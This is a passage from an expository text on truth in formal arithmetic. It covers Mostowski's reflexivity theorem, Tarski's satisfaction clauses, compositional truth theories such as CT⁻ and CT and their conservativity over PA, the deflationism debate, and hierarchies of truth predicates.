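2. Choose a partial truth definition Tr that covers all formulas of this kind. PA proves each axiom in F, and so, by the T-sentences, proves that each satisfies Tr. F is finite, so a single proof can deal with all of them.
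3. PA proves that the rules of logic preserve Tr.
4. By induction on the number of the line, every line of the proof satisfies Tr. (A line with free variables counts as true if it is true for all values of the variables.)
5. PA proves ¬Tr(⌜0 = S0⌝), so there is no such proof.

Step 4 uses an induction axiom for a formula that contains Tr. That axiom is usually more complicated than any axiom of F, which is how PA can prove Con(F) when F cannot.

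In 1952, Andrzej Mostowski published the result that PA is reflexive, meaning that it proves each of its finite parts consistent. It follows that no finite set of PA's axioms implies all the others. If a finite set F did, F would prove everything that PA proves, including Con(F), contrary to Gödel's second theorem. Michael Detlefsen, quoted in Tait's *re. mathematical induction* (1999), believed that this was at first the only known way to show that PA has no finite axiomatization. Czesław Ryll-Nardzewski published a more direct proof later in 1952.

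Even if a formula A only has to work for the axioms of PA, PA cannot both prove "every axiom of PA satisfies A" and have a finite part that proves A(⌜φ⌝) → φ for each axiom φ. Otherwise, that finite part and the sentence "every axiom of PA satisfies A" would together imply all of PA, giving PA a finite axiomatization, which it does not have. *A note on fragments of uniform reflection in second order arithmetic* (2022) gives this argument for theories about numbers and sets of numbers, and it carries over to PA.

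### Why PA still does not prove itself consistent

A proof in PA uses only finitely many axioms, and PA proves every finite set of its axioms consistent. Doesn't it follow that PA proves itself consistent? The two statements to keep apart are these:

- For each finite set F of PA's axioms, PA proves Con(F).
- PA proves that for every finite set F of PA's axioms, Con(F).

Mostowski's theorem is that, for each finite set of PA's axioms, PA proves that the set is consistent. The "for each" belongs to the metalanguage, and the proofs for larger sets use increasingly complicated truth definitions and induction axioms. A single proof in PA that every finite set of its axioms is consistent would be finite, so it could use only finitely many of these definitions and axioms. PA also proves that every PA-proof uses finitely many axioms, so it could then derive Con(PA). By Gödel's second incompleteness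 theorem, this is impossible if PA is consistent.

For each finite set of PA's axioms, the theory PA + ¬Con(PA) proves that the set is consistent, but it also proves that some finite set of PA's axioms is inconsistent. The first fact follows from Mostowski's result that every consistent extension of PA in the same language is reflexive (*Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems*, 2020). In the theory's models, the inconsistent set has a nonstandard code, and Mostowski's argument does not cover such sets.

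PA can formalize Mostowski's theorem and prove "for every finite set F of PA's axioms, PA proves Con(F)". Deriving "for every F, Con(F)" from this would require a reflection principle that PA doesn't have, namely that a sentence holds if PA proves it.

Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, argues that PA proves its own consistency if we state consistency as a scheme: 0 does not code a proof of 0 = 1, 1 does not code one, and so on. He describes an algorithm that turns any number n into a PA-proof of the nth instance, and PA proves that the algorithm always succeeds. When n codes a proof, the algorithm finds a partial truth definition that covers every line of that proof and checks that each line is true. Artemov accepts that PA cannot prove Con(PA), but holds that Con(PA) is stronger than consistency because, in nonstandard models, its quantifier also ranges over nonstandard elements.

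The theorem is correct, but it is weak evidence that PA is consistent. Artemov describes a trivial algorithm about which PA proves the same thing. Given n, it checks whether n codes a proof of 0 = 1. If not, it writes out the calculation, and if so, it derives the required sentence from the contradiction. He replies that only his own algorithm comes from a genuine informal proof of consistency, so the evidence for consistency has to come from that informal proof. A reply on the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list, also titled *Provability of Consistency*, argues that there is little new in recasting the familiar proofs for PA's fragments as a scheme. Another reply under that title points out that Con(PA) supports an inference that the separate instances of the scheme do not. If PA proves ∀xφ(x), where φ is a condition that an algorithm can check, we can conclude from Con(PA) that ∀xφ(x)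 is true, since a counterexample would let PA prove a contradiction.

### Tarski's clauses for satisfaction

A definition of truth for all of arithmetic has to come from a stronger theory. Tarski's starts with formulas that have free variables. The sentence ∀x(x + x = x) has the part x + x = x, which is neither true nor false until x has a value. So he first defined a relation between formulas and assignments, where an assignment a gives a number to each variable:

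- a satisfies s = t if and only if s and t have the same value when the variables have the values that a gives them.
- a satisfies ¬F if and only if a does not satisfy F.
- a satisfies F ∧ G if and only if a satisfies F and a satisfies G.
- a satisfies ∀xG if and only if G is satisfied by every assignment that agrees with a except perhaps on x.

The other connectives and ∃ can be defined from these. A sentence is true if every assignment satisfies it. In Cieśliński's example, an assignment satisfies x + x = x exactly when it gives x the value 0. Some assignments do this and others don't, so ∃x(x + x = x) is true and ∀x(x + x = x) is false.

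The clauses are not yet an explicit definition, because "satisfies" occurs on both sides. For any one sentence, we can apply them until the word disappears, but this only restates the sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains how to get a general definition. We define what it takes for a relation to obey all the clauses, and then say that there is such a relation.

### From the clauses to a definition

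Second-order arithmetic has the language of arithmetic plus variables X, Y, … for sets of numbers and a symbol ∈ for membership. Its induction axiom covers all sets, and its comprehension axioms provide the sets. For every formula φ(x) of the enlarged language in which X is not free, there is the axiom

∃X∀x(x ∈ X ↔ φ(x)).

A formula contains only finitely many variables, so a number can code the relevant part of an assignment, and another number can code the pair ⟨a, F⟩ of an assignment and a formula. A relation between assignments and formulas is then a set of numbers. Call X a satisfaction set if it obeys Tarski's clauses, with "⟨a, F⟩ ∈ X" in place of "a satisfies F". The definition is

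True(x) := x codes an arithmetical sentence, and there is a satisfaction set X such that ⟨a, x⟩ ∈ X for every assignment a.

This has the same form as Tr₀, with an infinite set in place of a finite record. Second-order arithmetic proves that a satisfaction set exists:

1. The pairs ⟨a, F⟩ in which F is an equation that a satisfies meet an arithmetical condition. By comprehension they form a set X₀.
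2. Suppose that Xₙ obeys the clauses for all formulas with at most n connectives and quantifiers. The clauses then determine which pairs to add for formulas with n + 1 of them, and comprehension gives the set Xₙ₊₁.
3. By induction there is such a set for every n, and these sets agree wherever they overlap.
4. By comprehension again, there is a set of all pairs that belong to some Xₙ. It is a satisfaction set.

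The partial definitions couldn't be joined in arithmetic because Tr₁, Tr₂ and the rest are formulas, and a variable can't range over what formulas mean. Second-order arithmetic can join X₀, X₁ and the rest because they are sets, and it has variables for sets. It can therefore prove a single sentence stating that every axiom of PA is true, show that the inference rules preserve truth, and conclude Con(PA).

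Murawski (1999) defines satisfaction for the language of PA in a weak fragment of second-order arithmetic, so the full theory isn't needed. Satisfaction can also be defined in set theory, because the natural numbers form a set there and so do all the pairs ⟨a, F⟩. Set theory can also define truth in any other structure whose domain is a set.

### Why the stronger theory has the same limit

Second-order arithmetic contains Q and can code its own formulas, so the diagonal lemma and Tarski's theorem apply to it too. The construction fails here because the language has formulas such as ∀X∃x(x ∈ X), and an assignment for them has to give a set of numbers to X. A number can't code an arbitrary infinite set, so the pairs ⟨a, F⟩ are no longer numbers, and a relation between assignments and formulas is no longer a set of numbers. Defining truth this way would require sets of sets of numbers, which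 second-order arithmetic lacks. Set theory has them, so it can define truth for second-order arithmetic.

The quantifiers in set theory's own language range over all sets, so a satisfaction relation for it would have to include a pair for every assignment of sets to variables, and there are too many of those to form a set. *Topics in Nonstandard Arithmetic 7* compares the role of infinite sets for PA to that of proper classes, collections too big to be sets, for set theory. Levy's Σₙ truth definitions are set theory's counterpart to the series Trₙ, and Mostowski's 1952 paper also showed that set theory proves each of its finite parts consistent. To cover truth for every sentence of set theory, one has to use a still richer language or add truth as an undefined symbol.

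## What can a theory prove once truth is added as a new symbol?

Set theory can define arithmetical truth because it has infinite sets. We can also give a theory a truth predicate without adding new objects, by adding an undefined symbol T to the language of arithmetic and then giving axioms for it. From here on, T stands for this symbol, not for a theory. The axioms below cover only arithmetical sentences, which do not contain T, so they avoid the liar paradox in the way Tarski proposed. The standard model satisfies every axiom for arithmetical truth in this section if we read T(x) as "x codes a true arithmetical sentence".

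The theories differ in what they prove about numbers. An extension of PA is conservative if every arithmetical sentence it proves is already a theorem of PA.

### The T-sentences alone

The simplest theory adds to PA the axiom T(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ for every arithmetical sentence φ. To see that it is conservative over PA, suppose it proves an arithmetical sentence ψ.

1. The proof is finite, so it uses only finitely many T-sentences, say those for φ₁, …, φₖ.
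2. Let τ(x) be the arithmetical formula (x = ⌜φ₁⌝ ∧ φ₁) ∨ … ∨ (x = ⌜φₖ⌝ ∧ φₖ).
3. Write τ for T throughout the proof. The T-sentences in it become theorems of PA, and ψ stays the same because it does not contain T.
4. With proofs of those theorems put in front, the result is a proof of ψ in PA.

This argument uses compactness, the fact that whatever follows from infinitely many axioms follows from finitely many of them. *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (2023) traces the argument to Tarski's definition of truth for finitely many sentences. It still works if we add induction axioms for formulas that contain T, since replacing T with τ turns each of them into an ordinary induction axiom of PA.

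Jeffrey Ketland states the result for "almost" any base theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Axiomatic Theories of Truth* (2005) explains that one exception is pure logic with no further axioms. The T-sentences imply that T applies to the code of 0 = 0 and not to the code of ¬(0 = 0), so the two codes must be different objects, but logic alone does not prove that two objects exist.

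The T-sentences are too weak to prove general laws about truth. For any particular φ and ψ, three T-sentences imply that φ ∧ ψ is true if and only if φ and ψ both are, but the theory does not prove this for all sentences at once. Tarski noticed that it also does not prove that for every sentence, either the sentence or its negation is true. Such a proof would use only finitely many T-sentences, so we could replace T with an arithmetical formula τ that applies only to the true sentences among those the T-sentences cover. PA would then prove that τ applies to every sentence or its negation. This is false because τ applies to only finitely many sentences, and PA, being sound, does not prove falsehoods.

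### Tarski's clauses as axioms

The general laws follow if we turn Tarski's clauses for satisfaction into axioms. Every number has a numeral, so truth can take the place of satisfaction. Let A and B stand for any arithmetical sentences, A(v) for any arithmetical formula with one free variable, and s and t for any terms without variables:

1. T(s = t) if and only if s and t have the same value.
2. T(¬A) if and only if not T(A).
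3. T(A ∧ B) if and only if T(A) and T(B).
4. T(A ∨ B) if and only if T(A) or T(B).
5. T(∀vA(v)) if and only if T(A(n̄)) for every number n.
6. T(∃vA(v)) if and only if T(A(n̄)) for some number n.

Each of the six axioms is a single sentence that quantifies over codes. Adding them to PA gives the theory CT⁻. "CT" stands for "compositional truth", and the minus sign means that the theory has induction only for formulas without T.

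CT⁻ proves every T-sentence. For example, axioms 5 and 6 imply that ∀x∃y(x = y + y) is true if and only if for every n there is an m such that T(n̄ = m̄ + m̄). By axiom 1, this holds if and only if every n equals m + m for some m, which is the original sentence. The proofs for longer sentences work the same way but take more steps.

CT⁻ is also conservative over PA, but this can't be proved by replacing T with an arithmetical formula. A formula that satisfied all six axioms would satisfy every T-sentence, which Tarski's theorem rules out. In 1981, Henryk Kotlarski, Stanisław Krajewski and Alistair Lachlan instead proved that every countable, recursively saturated model of PA has a satisfaction relation that obeys Tarski's clauses. Roughly, a model is recursively saturated if, for any list of requirements that an algorithm can produce, some element meets the whole list whenever each finite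 part of it is met by some element. Suppose that PA does not prove an arithmetical sentence ψ. Then PA + ¬ψ has a countable, recursively saturated model. Using the satisfaction relation to interpret T in that model gives a model of CT⁻ in which ψ is false, so CT⁻ does not prove ψ either.

The last step is not straightforward. Wcisło and Łełyk (2017) point out in *Notes on bounded induction for the compositional truth predicate* that the 1981 proof concerns satisfaction, and that it is not obvious how to adapt it to a truth predicate. In 2015, Ali Enayat and Albert Visser published a simpler construction of models for a language without function symbols, and Graham Leigh proved the full result by transforming proofs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a polynomial-time algorithm can now convert any CT⁻-proof of an arithmetical sentence into a PA-proof, so CT⁻ doesn't make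 proofs of these sentences dramatically shorter.

Although CT⁻ is conservative over PA, we cannot add T to every model of PA. Lachlan proved that a nonstandard model with a full satisfaction relation must be recursively saturated, and *Disjunctions with stopping conditions* (2018) gives a new proof. Many nonstandard models of PA are not recursively saturated, so the axioms of CT⁻ exclude them. Even so, every arithmetical sentence that holds in all the remaining models is provable in PA.

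### A true disjunction of falsehoods

Let D₁ be the false equation 0 = S0, and let Dₙ₊₁ be Dₙ ∨ 0 = S0, so that Dₙ is a disjunction of n copies of 0 = S0. By axiom 1, D₁ is not true. By axioms 1 and 4, Dₙ₊₁ is true if and only if Dₙ is. CT⁻ therefore proves ¬T(D₁), ¬T(D₂), ¬T(D₃) and so on.

CT⁻ does not prove that Dₙ, the disjunction of n copies of 0 = S0, is untrue for every n. The obvious proof is by induction on n, but the formula ¬T(Dₙ) contains T, and CT⁻ has no induction axioms for such formulas. In a nonstandard model, n can be an infinitely large element a, and some element Dₐ of the model satisfies the formula for "codes the disjunction of a copies of 0 = S0". Axiom 4 connects the truth of Dₐ with that of Dₐ₋₁, Dₐ₋₂ and so on, but counting down from a one step at a time never reaches an ordinary number, so nothing connects Dₐ with D₁. In some models of CT⁻, Dₐ is true.

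*Pathologies in satisfaction classes* (Abdul-Quader and Łełyk, 2023) studies how badly truth can behave in models of CT⁻. In some models, every disjunction of nonstandard length is true, whatever its disjuncts. In others, 0 = S0 becomes true when 2*a* negation signs or *a* existential quantifiers are put in front of it, for some nonstandard number *a*. There are also models in which φ(0) is true and φ(0 + 0) is not, for some nonstandard formula φ. The T-sentence for every sentence that anyone could write down still holds in all these models. But CT⁻ can't prove any generalization that fails in one of them.

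### Local, uniform and global reflection

A reflection principle for PA expresses that whatever PA proves is so. It comes in three strengths:

- **Local reflection:** □φ → φ, for every arithmetical sentence φ.
- **Uniform reflection:** ∀x(Prov(⌜φ(x̄)⌝) → φ(x)), for every arithmetical formula φ(x). Here ⌜φ(x̄)⌝ is the code of the sentence that results from putting the numeral of x into φ.
- **Global reflection:** ∀x(Prov(x) → T(x)), or in words, every theorem of PA is true.

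Local and uniform reflection are infinite schemes in the language of arithmetic, while global reflection is a single sentence that uses T. In CT⁻, global reflection implies the local scheme, because □φ gives T(⌜φ⌝) and the T-sentence then gives φ. A similar argument yields the uniform scheme. PA does not prove even local reflection, because by Löb's theorem it proves □φ → φ only when it proves φ.

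Uniform reflection also explains how the compositional axioms go beyond the T-sentences. Adding the uniform T-sentences, ∀x(T(⌜φ(x̄)⌝) ↔ φ(x)), to PA gives a theory that is likewise conservative over PA. This theory proves every instance of the law for conjunctions, and PA can verify that it does. Uniform reflection for the theory then allows us to infer the law itself from the provability of every instance. Volker Halbach showed in 2001 that all six compositional axioms follow in this way.

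### Proving that every theorem of PA is true

CT is CT⁻ with induction axioms for all formulas, including those that contain T. CT proves global reflection. A formula is called correct if T applies to every sentence formed by replacing its free variables with numerals. A → B abbreviates ¬A ∨ B.

1. **The axioms for S, + and ×.** There are finitely many, and PA proves them all. Their T-sentences show that they are true.
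2. **The induction axioms.** There are infinitely many, so one argument has to cover them all. Take any formula A(x), with numerals in place of any other free variables. Suppose that A(0) is true and that whenever A(n̄) is true, so is A(Sn̄). The condition "T(A(n̄))" on n contains T. Induction for this condition gives T(A(n̄)) for every n, and axiom 5 gives T(∀xA(x)). So the induction axiom for A is true.
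3. **The axioms of logic.** For A → (B → A), the axioms for ¬ and ∨ suffice. For ∀xA(x) → A(t), we also have to show that A(t) is true if A(n̄) is, where n is the value of t. This takes an induction on the number of connectives and quantifiers in A, again with T in the induction formula.
4. **The rules.** If A and A → B are correct, then so is B, by the axioms for ¬ and ∨. If A(x) is correct, then so is ∀xA(x), by axiom 5.
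5. **Whole proofs.** Consider the condition "in every PA-proof with at most n lines, every line is correct". It holds for n = 0. If it holds for n, then in a proof with n + 1 lines the first n are correct, and the last is correct by steps 1 to 4. Induction on n, for a formula that contains T, covers proofs of every length.
6. **Global reflection.** Every sentence that PA proves is the last line of a proof, so it is true.
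7. **Consistency.** By axiom 1, 0 = S0 is not true. So PA does not prove it, which is Con(PA).

Unlike PA's proofs that its own finite parts are consistent, CT's proof that PA is consistent does not need cut elimination, because T applies to arithmetical sentences of every complexity. But CT does not prove its own consistency. Repeating the argument for CT would require a second truth predicate that applies to sentences containing T.

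### How strong is CT?

CT proves the same arithmetical sentences as ACA, the theory of arithmetical comprehension. ACA is second-order arithmetic with full induction but comprehension axioms only for formulas without quantifiers over sets. In *Truth, Disjunction, and Induction* (2018), Enayat and Pakhomov credit the theorem to several logicians, including Solomon Feferman and Gaisi Takeuti.

ACA can be translated into CT by replacing sets with formulas that have one free variable, and "n belongs to A" with T(A(n̄)). For instance, the set of even numbers becomes the formula ∃y(v = y + y). By a comprehension axiom, the numbers satisfying some formula form a set, and in the translation that formula can serve as the set.

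The other direction uses the satisfaction sets X₀, X₁, …, where Xₙ covers formulas with at most n connectives and quantifiers. ACA proves by induction that there is an Xₙ for every n. It lacks the comprehension axiom needed to combine them into one set, but it can still define a sentence as true if some Xₙ covers it and every assignment satisfies it according to that Xₙ.

That induction is for the formula "there is a set Xₙ", which has a set quantifier. If we restrict induction in ACA to membership in a set, we get the weaker theory ACA₀, which is conservative over PA. Like CT⁻, ACA₀ can express much more than PA but proves nothing new about numbers.

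### The Tarski boundary

Enayat suggested the name "Tarski boundary" for the line between extensions of CT⁻ that are conservative over PA and those that aren't. Step 5 above needs induction only for a formula with a single unbounded quantifier, "for every PA-proof". The theory CT₀ has less induction than that, adding to CT⁻ only induction for formulas containing T whose quantifiers are all bounded. In 1986 Kotlarski published an argument that CT₀ proves global reflection, but around 2011 Visser and Richard Heck found a gap in it that nobody could readily fill. Wcisło and Łełyk showed that CT₀ isn't conservative over PA by defining in it a second truth predicate for which global reflection holds, so CT₀ proves Con(PA). Łełyk later proved that global reflection also holds in CT₀ for the original T, which makes CT₀ the same theory as CT⁻ plus global reflection.

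Some principles that do not mention induction turn out to be just as strong. In 2010 Cezary Cieśliński showed that CT₀ is equivalent to CT⁻ plus "whatever follows from true sentences in propositional logic is true". He also showed that it is enough to add "every theorem of first-order logic is true". This already makes all of PA's induction axioms true. For any formula A and number n, logic alone proves

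(A(0) ∧ ∀x(A(x) → A(Sx))) → A(n̄)

by n applications of modus ponens. If every theorem of logic is true, then this sentence is true for every n, and by axiom 5 so is the induction axiom for A.

Adding the axiom "all of PA's induction axioms are true" to CT⁻ still gives a conservative theory. Unlike PA, this theory can be finitely axiomatized, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some of its proofs are super-exponentially shorter than any PA proof of the same theorem. It proves that each induction axiom is true and that modus ponens never leads from truths to something untrue. It still can't prove that every theorem of PA is true, because that requires induction along the proof, as in step 5.

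The boundary between conservative and non-conservative truth axioms is different in set theory. In *Tarskian truth theories over set theory*, Enayat (2026) adds the compositional axioms to ZF, the standard axioms of set theory without the axiom of choice. The theory remains conservative over ZF if one adds either "whatever follows from true sentences in first-order logic is true" or "all axioms of ZF are true" on its own. Adding "all theorems of ZF are true" is not conservative, because it implies that ZF has a model. In PA, the principle about logic implies that the induction axioms are true, because every number has a numeral. This argument doesn't work in ZF, which has no such names for most sets.

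### The two halves of disjunctive correctness

By axiom 4, a disjunction of two sentences is true if and only if one of them is. Disjunctive correctness extends this to disjunctions of any finite length. Added to CT⁻, it rules out models in which Dₐ is true. Enayat and Pakhomov proved that CT⁻ with disjunctive correctness is the same theory as CT₀, so it proves Con(PA) and is not conservative. Before that, an unpublished 2011 paper by Enayat and Visser had contained a proof that it is conservative, but Cieśliński, Łełyk and Wcisło found a gap in that proof two years later.

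The principle has two halves:

- **DC-in:** a disjunction with a true disjunct is true.
- **DC-out:** a true disjunction has a true disjunct.

Cieśliński, Łełyk and Wcisło (2021) proved in *The two halves of disjunctive correctness* that DC-out alone is as strong as full disjunctive correctness, while DC-in is conservative. DC-in is conservative because of the models in which every disjunction of nonstandard length is true. DC-in can't fail for those disjunctions, and repeated use of axiom 4 proves it for disjunctions of standard length.

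Their argument for DC-out shows how it can replace induction. Take a list of sentences φ₀, φ₁, …, φ_c such that φ₀ is true and each φᵢ₊₁ is true if φᵢ is. We want to show, without induction for T, that every sentence on the list is true. Let ψ₀ be φ₀, and for j > 0 let

ψⱼ := ¬φⱼ → Eⱼ, where Eⱼ := ¬ψ₀ ∨ … ∨ ¬ψⱼ₋₁.

In words, ψⱼ states that if φⱼ fails, then some earlier ψ fails.

1. Suppose that some ψⱼ is not true. ψ₀ is true, so j > 0, and neither φⱼ nor Eⱼ is true.
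2. If j = 1, then φ₁ is true because φ₀ is, contrary to line 1. So j > 1.
3. Eⱼ is Eⱼ₋₁ ∨ ¬ψⱼ₋₁. Since it is not true, Eⱼ₋₁ is not true, but ψⱼ₋₁ is.
4. φⱼ₋₁ is not true, because otherwise φⱼ would be. Since ψⱼ₋₁ is true, Eⱼ₋₁ must then be true, which contradicts line 3. So every ψⱼ is true.
5. Now suppose that some φⱼ is not true. Again j > 0. Since ψⱼ is true, Eⱼ is true.
6. By DC-out, some disjunct ¬ψᵢ of Eⱼ is true. This contradicts line 4, so every φⱼ is true.

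Lines 1 to 4 need no induction because they refer back only one step. DC-out then applies to the whole list at once.

This principle about lists implies DC-in. Once part of a long disjunction is true, adding further disjuncts keeps it true, so the whole disjunction is true. With both halves, we can apply the principle to a proof in propositional logic, using a list made up of the conjunction of the first line, of the first two lines, and so on. This shows that whatever follows from true sentences in propositional logic is true, which gives CT₀ by Cieśliński's theorem of 2010. The proof assumes CT⁻ with an extra axiom, regularity, under which exchanging terms of equal value never changes a sentence's truth. Enayat (2023) notes in *Curious satisfaction classes* that it is unclear whether the result holds without regularity.

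It follows that every conservative extension of CT⁻ with regularity has a model in which some true disjunction has no true disjunct. However, the axiom "a disjunction of any number of copies of φ is true if and only if φ is" is conservative, and it makes Dₐ false. Enayat also shows that in any countable, recursively saturated model of PA, one can choose T so that disjunctive correctness holds for all disjunctions with codes below an arbitrarily high point and fails only above it.

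In 2024 Wcisło proved that CT₀ is equivalent to CT⁻ plus the principles that every arithmetical sentence with the form of a propositional tautology is true, and that T applies to every quantifier-free sentence that is true under the arithmetical definition of truth for such sentences. When the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy revised its entry in November 2025, it was still open whether the principle about tautologies suffices on its own. In 2025 Wcisło showed that CT⁻ stays conservative if we add both the truth of all induction axioms and the collection scheme for formulas with T. By collection, if every x below some bound has a y that stands in a given relation to it, then a single bound suffices for all these y. Enayat proved that adding the collection scheme for T to the compositional axioms over ZF is also conservative.

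Nobody has yet found a natural non-conservative extension of CT⁻ that is weaker than CT₀, though logicians can construct artificial ones.

### Does this strength refute deflationism?

Deflationists about truth hold that "true" is only a logical device. It lets us endorse what someone said without repeating it, and it lets us generalize over sentences, as in "every theorem of PA is true". On this view truth has no nature of its own that could explain anything. In the late 1990s Shapiro (1998), in *Proof and Truth*, and Ketland independently argued that theories like CT refute deflationism:

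1. If truth is only a logical device, then adding it to a theory of numbers should not tell us anything new about numbers. A deflationist's theory of truth should therefore be conservative.
2. The T-sentences are conservative, but a deflationist also needs general laws about truth, such as the one for conjunctions.
3. PA with these laws proves Con(PA), which is a statement about numbers that PA does not prove.
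4. So truth is more than a logical device.

The argument had a precedent in the philosophy of mathematics. In 1980 Hartry Field proposed a version of physics without numbers. According to the blog post *Is the Role of Truth Merely Expressive?* (2013), Shapiro and others used Gödel's theorems to show that adding sets to such a theory can yield new theorems in its number-free language, and this suggested looking for a similar result about truth.

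Field answered Shapiro in *Deflating the conservativeness argument* (1999). He pointed out that step 3 is wrong as it stands, because CT⁻ has all the compositional laws and is conservative. Con(PA) becomes provable only when we extend induction to formulas containing T. Field attributes that extension to the nature of the natural numbers and not to truth, since new instances of induction would be just as legitimate for any other new predicate.

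Heck, in *The Logical Strength of Compositional Principles*, considers this reply correct as far as it goes but very misleading. If new instances of induction were the whole explanation, the T-sentences with induction for T should also prove more than PA, and they don't:

| Axioms for T | Induction for arithmetical formulas only | Induction for formulas with T too |
|---|---|---|
| T-sentences | conservative | conservative |
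| Compositional axioms | conservative (CT⁻) | proves Con(PA) (CT) |

Only the combination of new induction and the compositional laws is strong, so Field can attribute the strength to induction and Shapiro to the laws. Heck uses a finer measure of strength to decide between them. One theory interprets another if it can translate the other's symbols into its own language so that the other's axioms become theorems. PA interprets CT⁻, so the compositional axioms add no strength to PA by this measure, but PA is a special case because it proves each of its finite parts consistent. Over most other base theories, the compositional axioms add strength even without new induction, while the T-sentences almost never do. This favours Shapiro's side, because the added strength comes from the laws of truth themselves.

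Disjunctive correctness led to another argument, which does not use induction for T. Suppose Amy has written some axioms of PA in her notebook, and Beth claims that their conjunction implies Cathy's conjecture. If Beth is right, then Cathy's conjecture is true, and we can see this without knowing what any of them wrote. The reasoning assumes that a conjunction of finitely many truths is true. If we write a long conjunction as the negation of a disjunction of negations, this assumption follows from DC-out and is just as strong. In 2022 Kentaro Fujimoto used examples like this to argue that any adequate theory of truth must include the law for finite conjunctions, and therefore can't be conservative.

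Luo, Horsten and Roberts (2024), in *Truth and Finite Conjunction*, accept that the inference is valid but attribute its apparent strength to Fujimoto's expressing "finite" by coding finite sets as numbers. If finite sets are instead treated as sets, the same law is conservative over ZFC (ZF with the axiom of choice). They also give a version in second-order logic. Their reply blocks the argument as Fujimoto stated it, but the second-order version leaves out the induction axiom for sets, so the critic can again ask why a deflationist who understands the natural numbers should reason without full induction.

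Deflationists can also deny that their view requires a conservative theory of truth. Ketland concedes that no deflationist had ever stated the view in terms of conservativity, and Cieśliński's *The innocence of truth* examines whether the requirement belongs to deflationism. Deflationists who accept it lose generalizations of the kind they say the word "true" is for, because a conservative extension of CT⁻ can't prove that all theorems of logic are true. Those who reject it can use CT like everyone else, but they need some other account of what it means for truth to be only a logical device.

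## How does a hierarchy of truth predicates work, and where does it stop?

CT proves that every theorem of PA is true, but its predicate T covers only arithmetical sentences. T(⌜0 = 0⌝) is a theorem of CT that contains T, so CT cannot express that this theorem is true. We can add a second truth predicate for the language of CT, but it does not cover sentences that contain the second predicate itself, so we need a third, and so on.

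### The levels

Let L₀ be the language of arithmetic, and write T₀ for the truth predicate of CT. For each n, Tₙ is the truth predicate for the sentences of Lₙ, and adding the symbol Tₙ to Lₙ gives Lₙ₊₁.

| Sentence | Lowest language that contains it | Lowest predicate that applies to it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 = 0 | L₀ | T₀ |
| T₀(⌜0 = 0⌝) | L₁ | T₁ |
| T₁(⌜T₀(⌜0 = 0⌝)⌝) | L₂ | T₂ |

Each truth predicate needs its own axioms. Let U₀ be CT, and let U₁ be U₀ plus Tarski's clauses for T₁ and induction for formulas that contain T₁. An extra clause for the new basic sentences makes T₀(t) true₁ if and only if T₀ applies to the value of t. U₂, U₃ and the rest follow the same pattern. At every level, a further axiom restricts Tₙ to codes of sentences of Lₙ.

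The diagonal lemma holds in all these theories, so each level has a liar sentence λₙ for which Uₙ proves λₙ ↔ ¬Tₙ(⌜λₙ⌝).

1. λₙ contains the symbol Tₙ, so it belongs to Lₙ₊₁ and not to Lₙ.
2. Tₙ applies only to sentences of Lₙ, so Uₙ proves ¬Tₙ(⌜λₙ⌝).
3. By the equivalence, Uₙ proves λₙ.
4. The T-sentence for λₙ at the next level then gives Tₙ₊₁(⌜λₙ⌝).

So λₙ is trueₙ₊₁ and not trueₙ. Lines 2 and 4 don't contradict each other because they are about different predicates. "This sentence is trueₙ" also has a definite value, false, because it lies outside the range of Tₙ.

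### Each level proves the one below it sound

CT's proof that PA is sound carries over to each pair of neighbouring levels. The proof in U₁ that every theorem of U₀ is true₁ must also cover the axioms that U₀ adds to PA. Tarski's clauses for T₀ are handled like PA's axioms for S, + and ×, and the new induction axioms are handled like PA's induction axioms. U₁ therefore proves Con(U₀), U₂ proves Con(U₁), and so on.

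No level can do this for itself. Uₙ even refutes the sentence "every theorem of Uₙ is trueₙ", because λₙ is a theorem of Uₙ that is not trueₙ. If Uₙ is consistent, it also cannot prove the weaker claim that every theorem of Uₙ *in the language Lₙ* is trueₙ. Since 0 = S0 belongs to Lₙ and is not trueₙ, this claim implies Con(Uₙ), and by Gödel's second theorem a consistent Uₙ cannot prove Con(Uₙ).

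### Levels beyond the finite ones

The philosopher Saul Kripke gave an example that no finite level can handle. It is an endless sequence that begins with "snow is white", and each later sentence is the claim that the previous one is true. Each new use of "true" needs a higher subscript, so asserting that every sentence in the sequence is true requires a predicate above all the finite levels.

Its subscript is ω, the first infinite ordinal. Ordinals continue the counting numbers: after 0, 1, 2 and so on come ω, ω + 1, ω + 2, …, ω + ω, and later ω × ω and ω^ω. They measure the lengths of well-orderings, which are orderings where every non-empty collection has a least element, so no descending sequence goes on forever. For example, 0, 2, 4, …, 1, 3, 5, … is a well-ordering of the natural numbers with length ω + ω, in which the number 1 is at position ω. A limit ordinal is an ordinal other than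 0 that has no immediate predecessor, such as ω.

At a limit level, the language contains all the earlier truth predicates. For example, L_ω contains T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, and T_ω applies to its sentences. Each sentence of L_ω has only finitely many symbols, so it already belongs to some Lₙ, where T_ω agrees with Tₙ. But L_ω cannot define T_ω as "true at some finite level", because the n in Tₙ, like the n in Trₙ, is not a variable.

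Kripke (1975), in *Outline of a Theory of Truth*, complained that logicians had defined Tarski's hierarchy only for finite levels, and that continuing it was mathematically far from trivial. One difficulty is that ordinals are abstract sets, which can't be plugged into a formula, as a post titled *Kripke's outline of a theory of truth* on the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list points out. A usable theory therefore needs names for ordinals. Logicians now usually fix a definable well-ordering of numbers and use the numbers as subscripts, as in the even–odd example. *Conservativity spectra and generalized Ignatiev model* (2022) defines a hierarchy in this way. It has a predicate T_α for each α in the ordering, and its axioms are T-sentences extended to formulas with free variables.

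The match between CT and ACA, in which formulas stand in for sets, extends to the higher levels. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, iterating CT corresponds to iterating ACA, and the whole hierarchy corresponds to ramified analysis, where sets of numbers come in levels and the definition of a set may quantify only over sets of lower levels. A definition that quantifies over the arithmetically definable sets becomes a formula containing T₀, and T₁ is needed to express that a number belongs to the set it defines.

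### How far may one climb?

The construction does not have to stop at any particular ordinal, but one needs a reason to trust each level. The natural reason is that all the earlier levels are sound. This argument uses transfinite induction, the principle that a property holds of every index up to a if it holds of each index whenever it holds of all smaller ones. The principle is safe only if the indices up to a are well-ordered, which requires proof. For any sound theory whose axioms an algorithm can recognize, some computable well-orderings are too long for the theory to prove that they are well-orderings.

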